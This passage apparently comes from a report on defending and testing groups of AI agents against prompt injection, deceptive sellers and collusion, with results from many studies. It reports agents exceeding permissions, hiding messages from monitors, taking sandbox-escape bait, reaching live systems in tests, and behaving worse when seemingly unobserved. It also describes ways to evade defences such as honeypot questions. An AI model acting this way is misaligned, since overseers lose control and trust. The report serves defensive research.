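In a later version of the paper, ordinary software checks that each rewritten message fits a fixed format. Abdelnabi and colleagues also compared their data firewall with a simpler filter that either passes or blocks each piece of data whole. Such a filter has to reveal too much or too little when, for example, a travel insurer needs to know that a customer requires heart monitoring but not the diagnosis. With GPT-5 as the assistant, privacy attacks succeeded 67.3% of the time against the simpler filter and 5.5% of the time against the newer firewalls.

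A fixed format suits travel bookings better than open-ended work. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes free-form communication as essential for agents to handle a wide range of tasks. In a fixed format, a supplier with an unusual but useful offer may have no field for it.

Simple filters between an agent and its tools can also work well. *Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that a pair of them, one removing unnecessary data from tool requests and one cleaning the results, either stopped every attack or had the lowest rate of successful attacks on four public benchmarks. A score of zero could also mean that the benchmarks are too weak, a possibility raised in the paper's full title.

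### Permission checks outside the model

A filter made from a language model can be fooled like any other model. Permission checks avoid this by letting the model propose an action while ordinary software decides whether to carry it out. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) requires such designs to keep an agent within the authority delegated to it, even if an attacker fully controls the agent's output. Three of the four widely used agent frameworks that the paper examined had no built-in confinement, and the fourth had only partial confinement.

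*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a checker that records every message, tool call and result, along with what may have influenced each one. A rule can then block any email that goes to an outsider, contains secret data and depends on untrusted text. None of these conditions is suspicious alone, and they may arise in different agents.

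The researchers tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks in which attackers plant instructions in tool results. All the setups below used GPT-4o and repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Added defence | Attack success | Legitimate tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Only tools that the request seems to need | 3.1% | 73.4% |
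| FORGE, rules for individual actions | 0.9% | 62.5% |
| FORGE, strict control of information flow | 0.6% | 33.2% |

Moving from the simple tool filter to strict control prevents another 2.5 successful attacks per hundred attempts, but the agent completes 40 fewer legitimate tasks per hundred. An operator might accept that for an agent that handles large payments, but wouldn't for one that books restaurants.

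Permission checks don't have to make agents less useful. In simulated airline customer service, FORGE raised task success from 74.7% to 81.5%, because an agent that broke a rule received an explanation and could try again. In a group of agents studying drug side effects, FORGE cut unauthorised database queries from 40 to none over 15 trials, and every answer remained correct. Both cases already had clear rules. Checks seem to reduce usefulness more when software has to infer from a short request what the user would have allowed.

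Checking actions one at a time can miss harmful combinations. An agent allowed to read confidential files and send emails can leak the files without breaking either permission. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, defines an agent's scope as the resources $R$, actions $A$ and classes of data $D$ it may use, together with a set $X$ of forbidden combinations of actions. When that agent delegates to another, whose own role has the scope $(R',A',D',X')$, the second agent works within

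$$(R\cap R',\;A\cap A',\;D\cap D',\;X\cup X')$$

The second agent may use only what both scopes allow, and it inherits every prohibition from both. Each agent in a chain can therefore pass on no more authority than it has. If the practice's supplier-facing agent can't spend money, the agents it delegates to can't spend any on its behalf.

Muruaga tested this by inserting the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate call, as if the attack had already succeeded, so the result didn't depend on any model resisting manipulation. Data theft on AgentDojo fell from 75–100%, depending on the type of task, to 0%. Forbidden combinations don't cover every harmful act, so the system also checked the agent's actions against a task declared at the start, which cut successful manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. The share of legitimate tasks that agents completed fell by 8.6 and 13.9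 percentage points in the two settings tested.

The guarantee against forbidden combinations holds only if someone has listed them all and an attacker's influence ends with the session. The second condition failed in the glove seller's case, where the seller's false claim about a deposit stayed in the practice's shared notes for two weeks.

Some overreach is easier to prevent. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, gave agents permission to act on other agents' resources that their tasks didn't involve. No agent did so when its list of actions left out that option. When the list included it and the agents were competing for a stated payoff, Claude Sonnet 4.5 overstepped in all 52 episodes. An operator can reduce this risk by not listing actions an agent doesn't need, though a hostile peer might tell the agent about them. Two kinds of outside check also blocked every violation, but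 Kanchi stresses that an agent can still cause harm while acting only on the resources its task involves.

### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

A system called CaMeL divides an agent's work between two models. The first reads only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps to take. The second reads emails, web pages and other untrusted material but has no tools. An instruction hidden in an email can distort the second model's summary, but it can't add a step to the program.

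Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that this protection can fail when agents delegate to each other, even if each one uses CaMeL. In their example, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to go to Julie on Slack:

1. A database agent retrieves the applicants' records, which contain a hidden instruction to email them to an outsider.
2. A coordinating agent summarises the records without letting the text change its own plan.
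3. It puts the summary into a request to a notification agent.
4. The notification agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so it adds the email to its plan.

The researchers call this "boundary laundering" because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction as it passes from one agent to the next. They also prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any hierarchy of two or more such agents has this weakness if even one tool can return untrusted data.

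The multi-CaMeL defence gives each request two channels. One carries the instruction, such as "send the provided content to the provided recipient", and the other carries the content, such as a summary, as a value that the planning model can't read. The software refuses any request that mixes the two.

On a version of AgentDojo adapted for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 12.9% is an average across models. Without protection, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 may still need protection, because the researchers cite large tests in which adaptive attackers had some success against every leading model they tried.

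Most of the loss in task success comes from CaMeL itself. On a separate set of professional tasks, protecting each agent individually reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 with the two strongest models. Securing the links between agents reduced it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point with the two strongest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues expect better models to perform better under the restrictions. But they tested only hierarchies in which one agent gives orders to others. A buyer and seller negotiating as equals have no shared user whose request could set the plan in advance.

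### Identity, provenance and reputation

Digital signatures let an agent confirm who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a scheme in which a tool's provider signs each version of its description and the permissions it needs. This would reveal if someone swapped a trusted tool's description for a malicious one, although a dishonest provider could sign the malicious version itself. Other schemes give agents credentials that they can pass on only with equal or narrower powers, or let a principal withdraw authority partway through a task.

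A signature can't prove that the sender is honest. The glove seller could register a real company, obtain a valid certificate and sign every lie it tells. In Boots's experiment, coordinators that knew who was writing to them still overstepped in nearly half of the episodes.

Provenance, a record of where each claim came from, helps an agent notice when three reviews share one author, but a claim can be false even when its source is recorded. Zhou and Zhang, like Boots, also separate evidence from permission. An agent can use a trusted directory to find a recipient's address, but not to determine what it may send there.

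Supporters of identity systems can reply that identity makes punishment possible. Chugh and colleagues propose five layers of protection, with identity at the bottom. The layers above it are, in order, reliable message delivery, limits on what agents may do, rules for particular kinds of conversation, and investigation and penalties. They argue that agents often can't tell deception from honest talk at the time, so some of the protection has to come from penalising liars afterwards. The threat of a penalty deters a seller only if it can't easily return under another name.

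Reputation tries to predict honesty from past behaviour. Suppose 5% of suppliers are hostile and each of those cheats in 30% of its deals. After ten clean deals with one supplier, the probability that it is hostile falls to

$$\frac{0.05\times 0.7^{10}}{0.95+0.05\times 0.7^{10}}\approx 0.15\%$$

That is well below the 1% limit. But if hostile suppliers always behave well for ten deals and cheat on the eleventh, ten clean deals leave the probability at 5%. The seller may even have profited while building its record. It could also skip the wait by buying an established account or trading with accomplices.

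A marketplace can make this less profitable by giving little weight to small sales between connected accounts, or by holding a bond larger than the amount the seller could steal. A buyer can limit how much it risks, however good the seller's record looks. But each of these measures burdens honest new sellers, who have no record and perhaps no money for a bond. Reputation can also harm honest agents directly, as when testers on Microsoft's platform started a pile-on against one.

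### Cutting suspect agents off

Research on risks from interaction between agents is still largely exploratory, according to the survey *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026). One defence, *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), uses the structure of the group. After each round of conversation, it maps which agents wrote to which and what they wrote. A neural network trained on earlier attacks estimates the probability that each agent is compromised, and the system cuts the suspects' outgoing links, so they can still receive messages but can't pass anything on.

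The detector was trained on groups of eight agents and then used on larger groups without retraining. In a group of 80, the share of agents behaving maliciously or wrongly after three rounds fell from 22.8% to 2.2%. In a group of 65, it fell from 50.8% to 11.5%. However, some attacks through tools became more successful. When agents running on Claude 3.5 Haiku were arranged around a central agent, the share rose from 16.7% to 25.0%.

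G-Safeguard can't prevent the first capture, because it acts only after suspicious messages have been sent. It may still stop a false rumour from spreading, but it may be too late to stop a single payment. The detector may also miss a polite, reworded request from a genuine colleague.

When most agents are honest, even a fairly accurate detector can cut off more honest agents than compromised ones. Suppose 4 of 80 agents are compromised and a detector classifies each type correctly 80% of the time. It would cut off about 3 compromised agents and 15 honest ones. If one of the 15 coordinated the others, the group's work might stop, and an attacker could try to cause this by making an honest coordinator look suspicious. An operator could have a person review uncertain cases, or block only a suspect's riskier requests. The false-memory "vaccines" tested in the simulated laboratory keep all the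 agents connected, but they rely on the agents themselves to resist manipulation.

### Persuasion that looks honest

An input firewall might reduce the glove seller's message to a product, a price, a stock level and a refundable deposit. Every field would be valid, even though the price and stock level are false. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that their firewall lets such data through and may make the deception harder to spot, because it removes pushy language that could have made the buyer suspicious. About three-quarters of the security attacks that still succeeded in the later tests involved steering the user's preferences, mostly by offering genuine insurance products that the user didn't need.

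A plan fixed in advance has the same gap. If the plan is to find the cheapest supplier with stock and order from it, a seller can get the order by giving a false price, without adding a step to the plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call a related effect "branch steering", in which untrusted data determines which of the planned paths the agent takes. They don't count it as a breach of their guarantee.

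Abdelnabi and colleagues reply that lying about goods is an old kind of fraud, and that markets already deal with it through platform checks, legal liability and reputation. They suggest comparing prices with trusted references and flagging implausible ones, but concede that some future agent markets may lack these institutions. Muruaga argues that permission checks can limit what an agent does and which actions it combines, but cannot ensure that a permitted action is wise.

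The practice can move that line through the rules it chooses. A rule requiring the manager's approval for any payment before delivery would stop the agent from sending the deposit on its own, whatever the seller called it. The manager would still need to see more than the agent's summary, because "refundable deposit due" sounds routine. Software could show her the name on the bank account next to the supplier's registered name, so she could see that they don't match without having to judge the seller's honesty.

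## How defences for groups of agents can be tested

In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues called for security tests of groups of agents and listed four things to measure. Researchers have since begun to measure all four.

| What to measure | Work that has appeared since | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Whether several agents can get past safeguards that stop one | Chugh and colleagues' scheduling experiments, where five agents each asked about a different day | Whether agents would devise such a plan themselves |
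| Whether cooperation survives hostile members, and how the network's shape affects this | Peigné and colleagues' simulated laboratory, Boots's twelve-agent networks | What happens when the attacker captures the agent in charge |
| Whether agents can manipulate other agents or people, or extract information from them | The scams in SEA, Microsoft's attacks on its live network | How well defences hold up against attackers that have practised on them |
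| Whether an attack can use one agent to reach others | Microsoft's relay message | How attacks travel between agents that belong to different companies |

Defences have been tested less than attacks. Neither the false-memory vaccines nor the browser defence Supervisor was tested against an attacker that adapted to it. When the attacker doesn't adapt, a low attack success rate could come from a good defence or a weak attacker.

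### Building a test

Suppose the dental practice wants to know whether a new permission check protects its three purchasing agents from the glove seller. A sound test needs four parts:

1. A legitimate task with a known right answer. The agents must order 200 boxes of gloves by Friday, within a budget, and several honest suppliers can fill the order.
2. A hostile agent with a stated goal and limits. It wins if the practice's money reaches its account. It may send up to 20 messages as a supplier, but it can't edit the practice's notes or write to the paying agent. The tester also records what it knows about the defence.
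3. A matched run without the attack. An honest seller takes the hostile one's place and sends about as many messages, and everything else stays the same.
4. The same pair of runs without the permission check.

With 100 runs of each type, the results might look like this:

| | Honest seller: agents complete the order | Hostile seller: agents pay the deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Without the check | 90 | 40 |
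| With the check | 70 | 10 |

The check prevents 30 thefts per hundred hostile sellers and loses 20 good orders per hundred honest ones. If a good order is worth 10 and a theft costs 990, the check saves more than it loses once more than about 0.7% of sellers are hostile. The runs with an honest seller show how many good orders the check loses. The runs without the check show that the attack works on an unprotected group. A tester has to establish this before drawing conclusions from a low number in the bottom row.

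A single pass or fail for each run would hide where an attack stopped, so the tester should keep four scores:

| Score | Evidence in the glove test |
|---|---|
| Belief | An agent writes in the shared notes that the deposit is routine |
| Attempted action | An agent asks for the payment |
| Executed action | The money leaves the account |
| Clean-task success | With an honest seller, the agents place the right order within the budget |

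Boots's testbed counted attempted and executed actions separately, while SEA counted an attack only if a harmful action went through. The difference matters when someone later changes the system. If the agents request the deposit in 40 runs and the software blocks 38 of the requests, the agents are as easy to deceive as before. An operator who then loosened the software's rules would lose nearly all the protection.

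Belief is the hardest of the four to measure. An agent may act on a claim it doubts, as some did in the scheduling experiments. Asking the agent what it believes could also make it suspicious. Testers can avoid this by copying the state of the run and questioning the copy while the original continues.

Software can check whether money moved, but testers often use a language model to judge vaguer outcomes, and the choice of model can change the result. *ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026) compared tests run by a large model with tests run by a small local one. Overall scores differed by no more than 0.4 points in seven of eight comparisons. In the eighth, a customer-support agent scored 6.60 with the large model and 9.00 with the small one, apparently because the small model missed a subtle failure. Bousetouane's company makes the test software, but this result does not favour it.

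Tests of a group also have to vary its makeup and conditions. The tester could include no hostile agents, one, or three that vouch for each other; arrange the practice's agents in a chain, as equals or under a manager; and allow 1, 10 or 50 messages of contact. Testing each setup with and without a defence gives $3\times3\times3\times2=54$ combinations, or 16,200 runs at 300 per combination.

Testers have to run the whole group each time and count each run as one result. Twelve agents that read each other's notes don't give twelve independent results, because one false note can mislead all of them. Counting agents instead of groups would greatly overstate the precision of the findings.

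### Matched traps in AgentLSD

*AgentLSD*, published in September 2026, is a good model of matched testing, although it tests agents one at a time. Its agents solve "capture the flag" challenges, in which they exploit a deliberate weakness in a website to obtain a secret string, the flag. An agent succeeds only by submitting the exact flag, so nobody has to judge its answer. The researchers wrote 11 new challenges, kept them unpublished and generated a new flag for every run, which ruled out memorised solutions.

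They then added traps to the websites without changing how to solve the challenges:

1. A researcher writes a template for the trap. It states what mistake the trap should cause, where on the page it belongs and what text it contains, with blanks for details such as a fake web address.
2. A program fills in the blanks from a fixed random seed, so that anyone can generate the identical trap. It rejects a fake address that matches one listed as part of the real solution.
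3. During the run, the website produces its normal page, and a separate piece of software adds the trap before the agent receives it. The weakness, the way to exploit it and the program that checks the flag all stay the same.
4. A browser loads the page to confirm that the trap arrives as intended, for example as visible text, hidden text or a label for screen readers. The website also logs when it serves the trap and when the agent visits a fake address.

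Without the last step, an agent that never received the trap would look just like one that resisted it.

The researchers used 14 traps. Four pointed the agent towards a false goal, such as a fake administrator's page. Three advertised a tempting file or address, three made a wrong result look confirmed, three encouraged pointless extra work, and one made a hint seem authoritative. Each run contained one trap, and nobody warned the agents.

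Six models first tried the challenges without traps and captured 136 of 330 flags, or 41%. The researchers then tested the three strongest models they could run on their own machines against all 14 traps. They report results only for the five challenges the models solved most often, because a trap can't lower the success of an agent that always fails.

| Model | Flags captured without traps, all challenges | Trapped runs in which the agent visited a decoy | Success when it visited one | Success when it didn't |
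|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 31B | 28 of 55 | 39% | 70% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 24 of 55 | 57% | 87% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 23 of 55 | 47% | 28% | 65% |

Gemma captured almost as many flags with the traps as without them, while DeepSeek captured somewhat fewer. Traps that offered a false goal or a tempting address typically cut the number GPT-OSS captured by between half and two-thirds. GPT-5 captured the most flags without traps, 32 of 55, but it also captured fewer when it faced the five most damaging traps.

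The traps were more consistent at wasting the agents' effort. Successful runs without traps took about 10 to 30 turns. With traps, agents that still captured the flag typically needed 20 more turns and 2,000 more reasoning tokens. One fake error page added 39 turns to a task that Gemma usually finished in about 10. Gemma still solved the task every time, so a test that recorded only success would have found no effect.

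*AgentLSD* concludes that models that do better on clean tasks also resist deception better. The evidence is weak, because DeepSeek and GPT-OSS were one flag apart without traps but far apart with them. The paper also concludes that leaving decoys quickly matters more than avoiding them. GPT-OSS spent a median of about 14 steps on decoys, compared with about 4 for the other two models. This second conclusion may be right, but the last two columns of the table can't establish it. The researchers chose which runs contained a trap, but visits to decoys depended on the agents' behaviour. An agent that is already stuck may be more likely to visit a decoy, so only the comparison between trapped and clean runs isolates the effect of the trap.

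The samples are also small, with five runs for each combination of model, challenge and trap. An agent that succeeds in all five could have a true success rate as low as 55%. The researchers didn't add harmless text of the same length to the clean pages, so a little of the extra effort may come from reading longer pages. They acknowledge both limits.

Checking that an attack reached the agent being tested is more important in a group. If the practice's supplier-facing agent leaves the seller's claim out of its notes, the paying agent never faces the attack, so its good behaviour doesn't show whether it would resist. The tester needs a record of what each agent received at every handoff.

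Cost also limits testing. GPT-5's 55 runs without traps cost nearly $100, so the researchers didn't give it the full test. At that price per run, the 16,200 runs for the dental practice would cost about $30,000, even if each run involved only one agent.

### Comparing agent designs

An agent's resistance depends on its harness as well as its model. *Agent-Fence* (Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agent designs on the same model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to measure how much the design matters. Each agent worked through research questions over several turns while the attacker gradually introduced hostile material through channels the agent normally reads. The tests covered 14 classes of attack, which fall roughly into six groups.

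| Target | Classes of attack | Average break rates that the paper gives |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection | Below 20% for both |
| Memory and goals | Corrupting stored state, manipulating plans, replacing the objective | 44% for plans |
| Information | Poisoning a document store, poisoning web search results | 47% for document stores |
| Tools | Hijacking tool use, abusing code execution | 22% for code execution |
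| Roles and authority | Confusing agents' roles, abusing delegation, confusing who may authorise what | 18% for delegation, 54% for authorisation |
| Costs and secrets | Running up the operator's bill, extracting the model's private reasoning | 62% for the bill |

Puppala and colleagues count a security break only if the run's log contains evidence of it. Corrupted memory or goals made up 31% of the breaks, actions on the wrong party's authority 27%, and forbidden or unsafe tool use 24%. The other 18% were wrong answers that could be traced to the attack in the log. Ordinary mistakes don't count, so poor research isn't recorded as a security failure.

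AutoGPT had the highest average break rate, at 51%, followed by CrewAI (48%), BabyAGI (45%), OpenDevin (42%), Deep-Researcher (39%), Open-Researcher (36%), LlamaIndex (34%) and LangGraph (29%). Looser settings, such as wider access to tools or more retries, raised the rate for delegation attacks from 18% to 46% and for code execution from 22% to 49%, but raised the rates for poisoned documents and manipulated plans by less than 10 percentage points. Operators can therefore reduce some risks by tightening settings, but to reduce others they may have to redesign how the agent handles memory and plans. In tests on two of the designs, stopping the agent from saving memories cut breaks from poisoned documents and manipulated plans by up to 35%.

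These figures are inconsistent. The paper marks a design as exposed to an attack if the attack succeeds in at least 30% of runs, and it marks all eight designs as exposed to direct prompt injection. The average success rate for that attack should therefore be at least 30%, but the reported average is below 20%. The broad finding that designs differ is plausible, but the rates for particular attacks are too doubtful to guide a choice between frameworks.

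### Why fixed attacks flatter a defence

*AgentLSD* fixed its traps before each run and notes that an attacker who adapted would change the results. The change can be large. Suppose a tester has 20 hostile messages, and a defence stops 19 of them completely but lets the last one succeed 60% of the time. The average success rate is $0.6/20=3\%$. An attacker who can see what works will go through the list until a message succeeds, then keep using that message. After three passes through the list, or 60 attempts, the attacker has a 94% chance of having found the message that works. From then on, it succeeds 60% of the time against the same defence.

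The later attackers of KataGo succeeded by adapting in this way, and so did Baldur when ARTEX first refused to run its program.

*GroupGuard* (2026) describes a defence for groups that would need an adaptive test. It asks suspicious agents multiple-choice "honeypot questions", with answers that range from harmless to malicious and carry rising scores. To choose a question $q$, it maximises the gap between the average scores of malicious and honest agents:

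$$f(q)=\mathbb{E}[\text{Score}_{\text{mal}}(q)]-\mathbb{E}[\text{Score}_{\text{ben}}(q)]$$

The system estimates the average scores of malicious and honest agents in a simulation where the malicious agents are known. If scores run from 0 to 3, and malicious agents average 2.5 while honest ones average 0.3, the gap is 2.2. But an attacker who knows about the questions can tell its agent to give the harmless answer every time. The malicious average then falls to 0, and the question no longer helps identify malicious agents.

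To test a defence against adaptive attackers, the tester should stop changing it, describe it to the attackers and allow them a set number of practice conversations, perhaps 1,000. The attackers then face tasks they haven't practised on. Reporting their success rate after several different amounts of practice is more useful than reporting a single rate, because it shows how much practice an attacker needs. If the developers change the defence in response, the attackers need a new round of practice, since otherwise they would be using fixed attacks designed for the old version. He and colleagues did not test their scam-resistant model this way.

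### What a test without failures can prove

Suppose the defended group faces 300 independent attacks and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be close to 1%. If the rate is $p$, the chance of no successes in 300 runs is $(1-p)^{300}$. The largest rate for which this chance is still 5% is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 1.0\%$$

An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts at a 1% success rate will succeed at least once with probability

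$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%$$

The same calculation gives the following limits for other numbers of runs.

| Runs without a successful attack | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | More than 99.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 99% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

Many published experiments on agents use 10 to 100 runs per condition. That is enough to show that an attack works half the time, but not that a defence fails rarely enough to protect an agent that meets hostile sellers every day.

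Comparing two good defences takes even more runs. If one defence lets through 1% of attacks and another 2%, a tester needs about 2,300 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing both defences against the same attacks can reduce this number, because much of the variation between runs then cancels out.

All these figures hold only if the attempts are independent. Sending the same message 300 times to the same model, with settings that make its replies nearly identical, is closer to one trial than to 300. An average success rate of 1% could also mean that one message in a hundred works every time. In that case, an attacker who repeated a single message would probably never succeed, but one who tried 100 different messages would have a 63% chance of finding one that works. The attacker could then reuse that message on every copy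 of the agent.

The limits also apply only to the attacks in the test. If an agent resists three thousand messages that demand urgent payment, that is almost no evidence that it would resist a seller who calls the payment a refundable deposit.

### Honeypot tests

A defence can also fail because an agent inside the group misbehaves when it has the chance. Hammond and colleagues point out that many safety methods rely on one agent checking another, and want researchers to test whether such agents collude. A honeypot test, which offers agents a chance to misbehave, is a suitable way to test for collusion.

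In the dental practice, the tester could tell the buying and paying agents that the payment log is down for an hour, then have a supplier offer them faster delivery if they skip the manager's approval. In the matched runs, the supplier makes the same offer while the log appears to be working. A hidden record captures the agents' actions in both cases. If they skip approval in 2% of runs when the log appears to be working and in 12% when it appears to be down, the difference of 10 percentage points is misbehaviour that depends on the agents seeming to be unobserved. A tester who only observed the agents openly would miss this difference and measure a rate of 2%.

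The hidden record must be independent of the agents meant to do the checking. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which one language model hid a message for another in ordinary-looking text while an equally capable model monitored them. GPT-4, a model from 2023, got such messages through undetected 26% of the time, compared with 18% for the older GPT-3.5. A tester who relied on the monitor's report would have counted these runs as free of collusion.

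*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a honeypot test at Anthropic that gives agents routine tasks and a tempting opportunity to exceed their limits. Recent Claude models took the opportunity in a fifth to a third of cases. The rate in any honeypot test depends on how tempting the tester makes the bait, so these tests are better for comparing models, or versions of a defence, than for predicting how often agents will misbehave in real work.

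### Realism and recognition

An agent that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. It might notice that the glove seller's website has no other customers, or that every supplier registered on the same day. A tester can measure the effect by running the same attack in a crude setting and a realistic one. Comparing runs in which the agent mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't gives weaker evidence, because a clumsy attack could make the agent suspect a test and also fail for other reasons.

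An agent that recognises it is being tested doesn't always change its behaviour, as the attacking agents in *Say Shibboleth* showed. It could even act more recklessly because it believes nothing is real, so testers can't assume that recognition always makes results look too good.

Simulations can mislead in other ways, as Wu and colleagues found when their attacks worked less often on copies of real websites. *AgentLSD* warns against applying its effect sizes directly to real security work, since its challenges are puzzles. Hammond and colleagues call for studies of how well tests and simulations match real deployments. The practice could start by running the same few attacks in a simulation and in a closed copy of its purchasing system. If the defence that does best in the simulation does worst in the copy, the simulation is a poor guide, however many runs it includes.

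### Protecting outsiders

A live trial is the most realistic test, but it can harm people who never agreed to take part. Even on Microsoft's internal network, the relay message ran up charges for the agents' principals. On an open network, a captured agent could forward the test message to another company's agents, which would be unable to detect that it was an experiment.

Closed tests can also give agents access to real systems. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests, and later disclosed a fourth. The first three happened because an outside partner's misconfigured test environment had a live internet connection, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026). The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, as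 such tests often require. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of best practices.

For the glove test, the practice should block outside connections by default and confirm the block before each run, rather than rely on telling the agents that they are in a simulation. It should use fake money and invented personal data, limit the total number of messages, and have someone on hand who can stop every agent at once. A unique code in each hostile message would help the practice trace any copy that escaped, but an agent might notice the code and realise it is being tested.

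Testing agents from different companies together requires the companies' agreement as well as isolation. Hammond and colleagues note that developers may have to coordinate because their agents will meet in the real world, but that commercial secrecy could hinder this. They suggest that governments could help, for instance through AI safety institutes. Such an institute could host a closed market where each company connects its agent without handing over the model. The practice's buying agent could then be tested against sellers that its developers had never seen.
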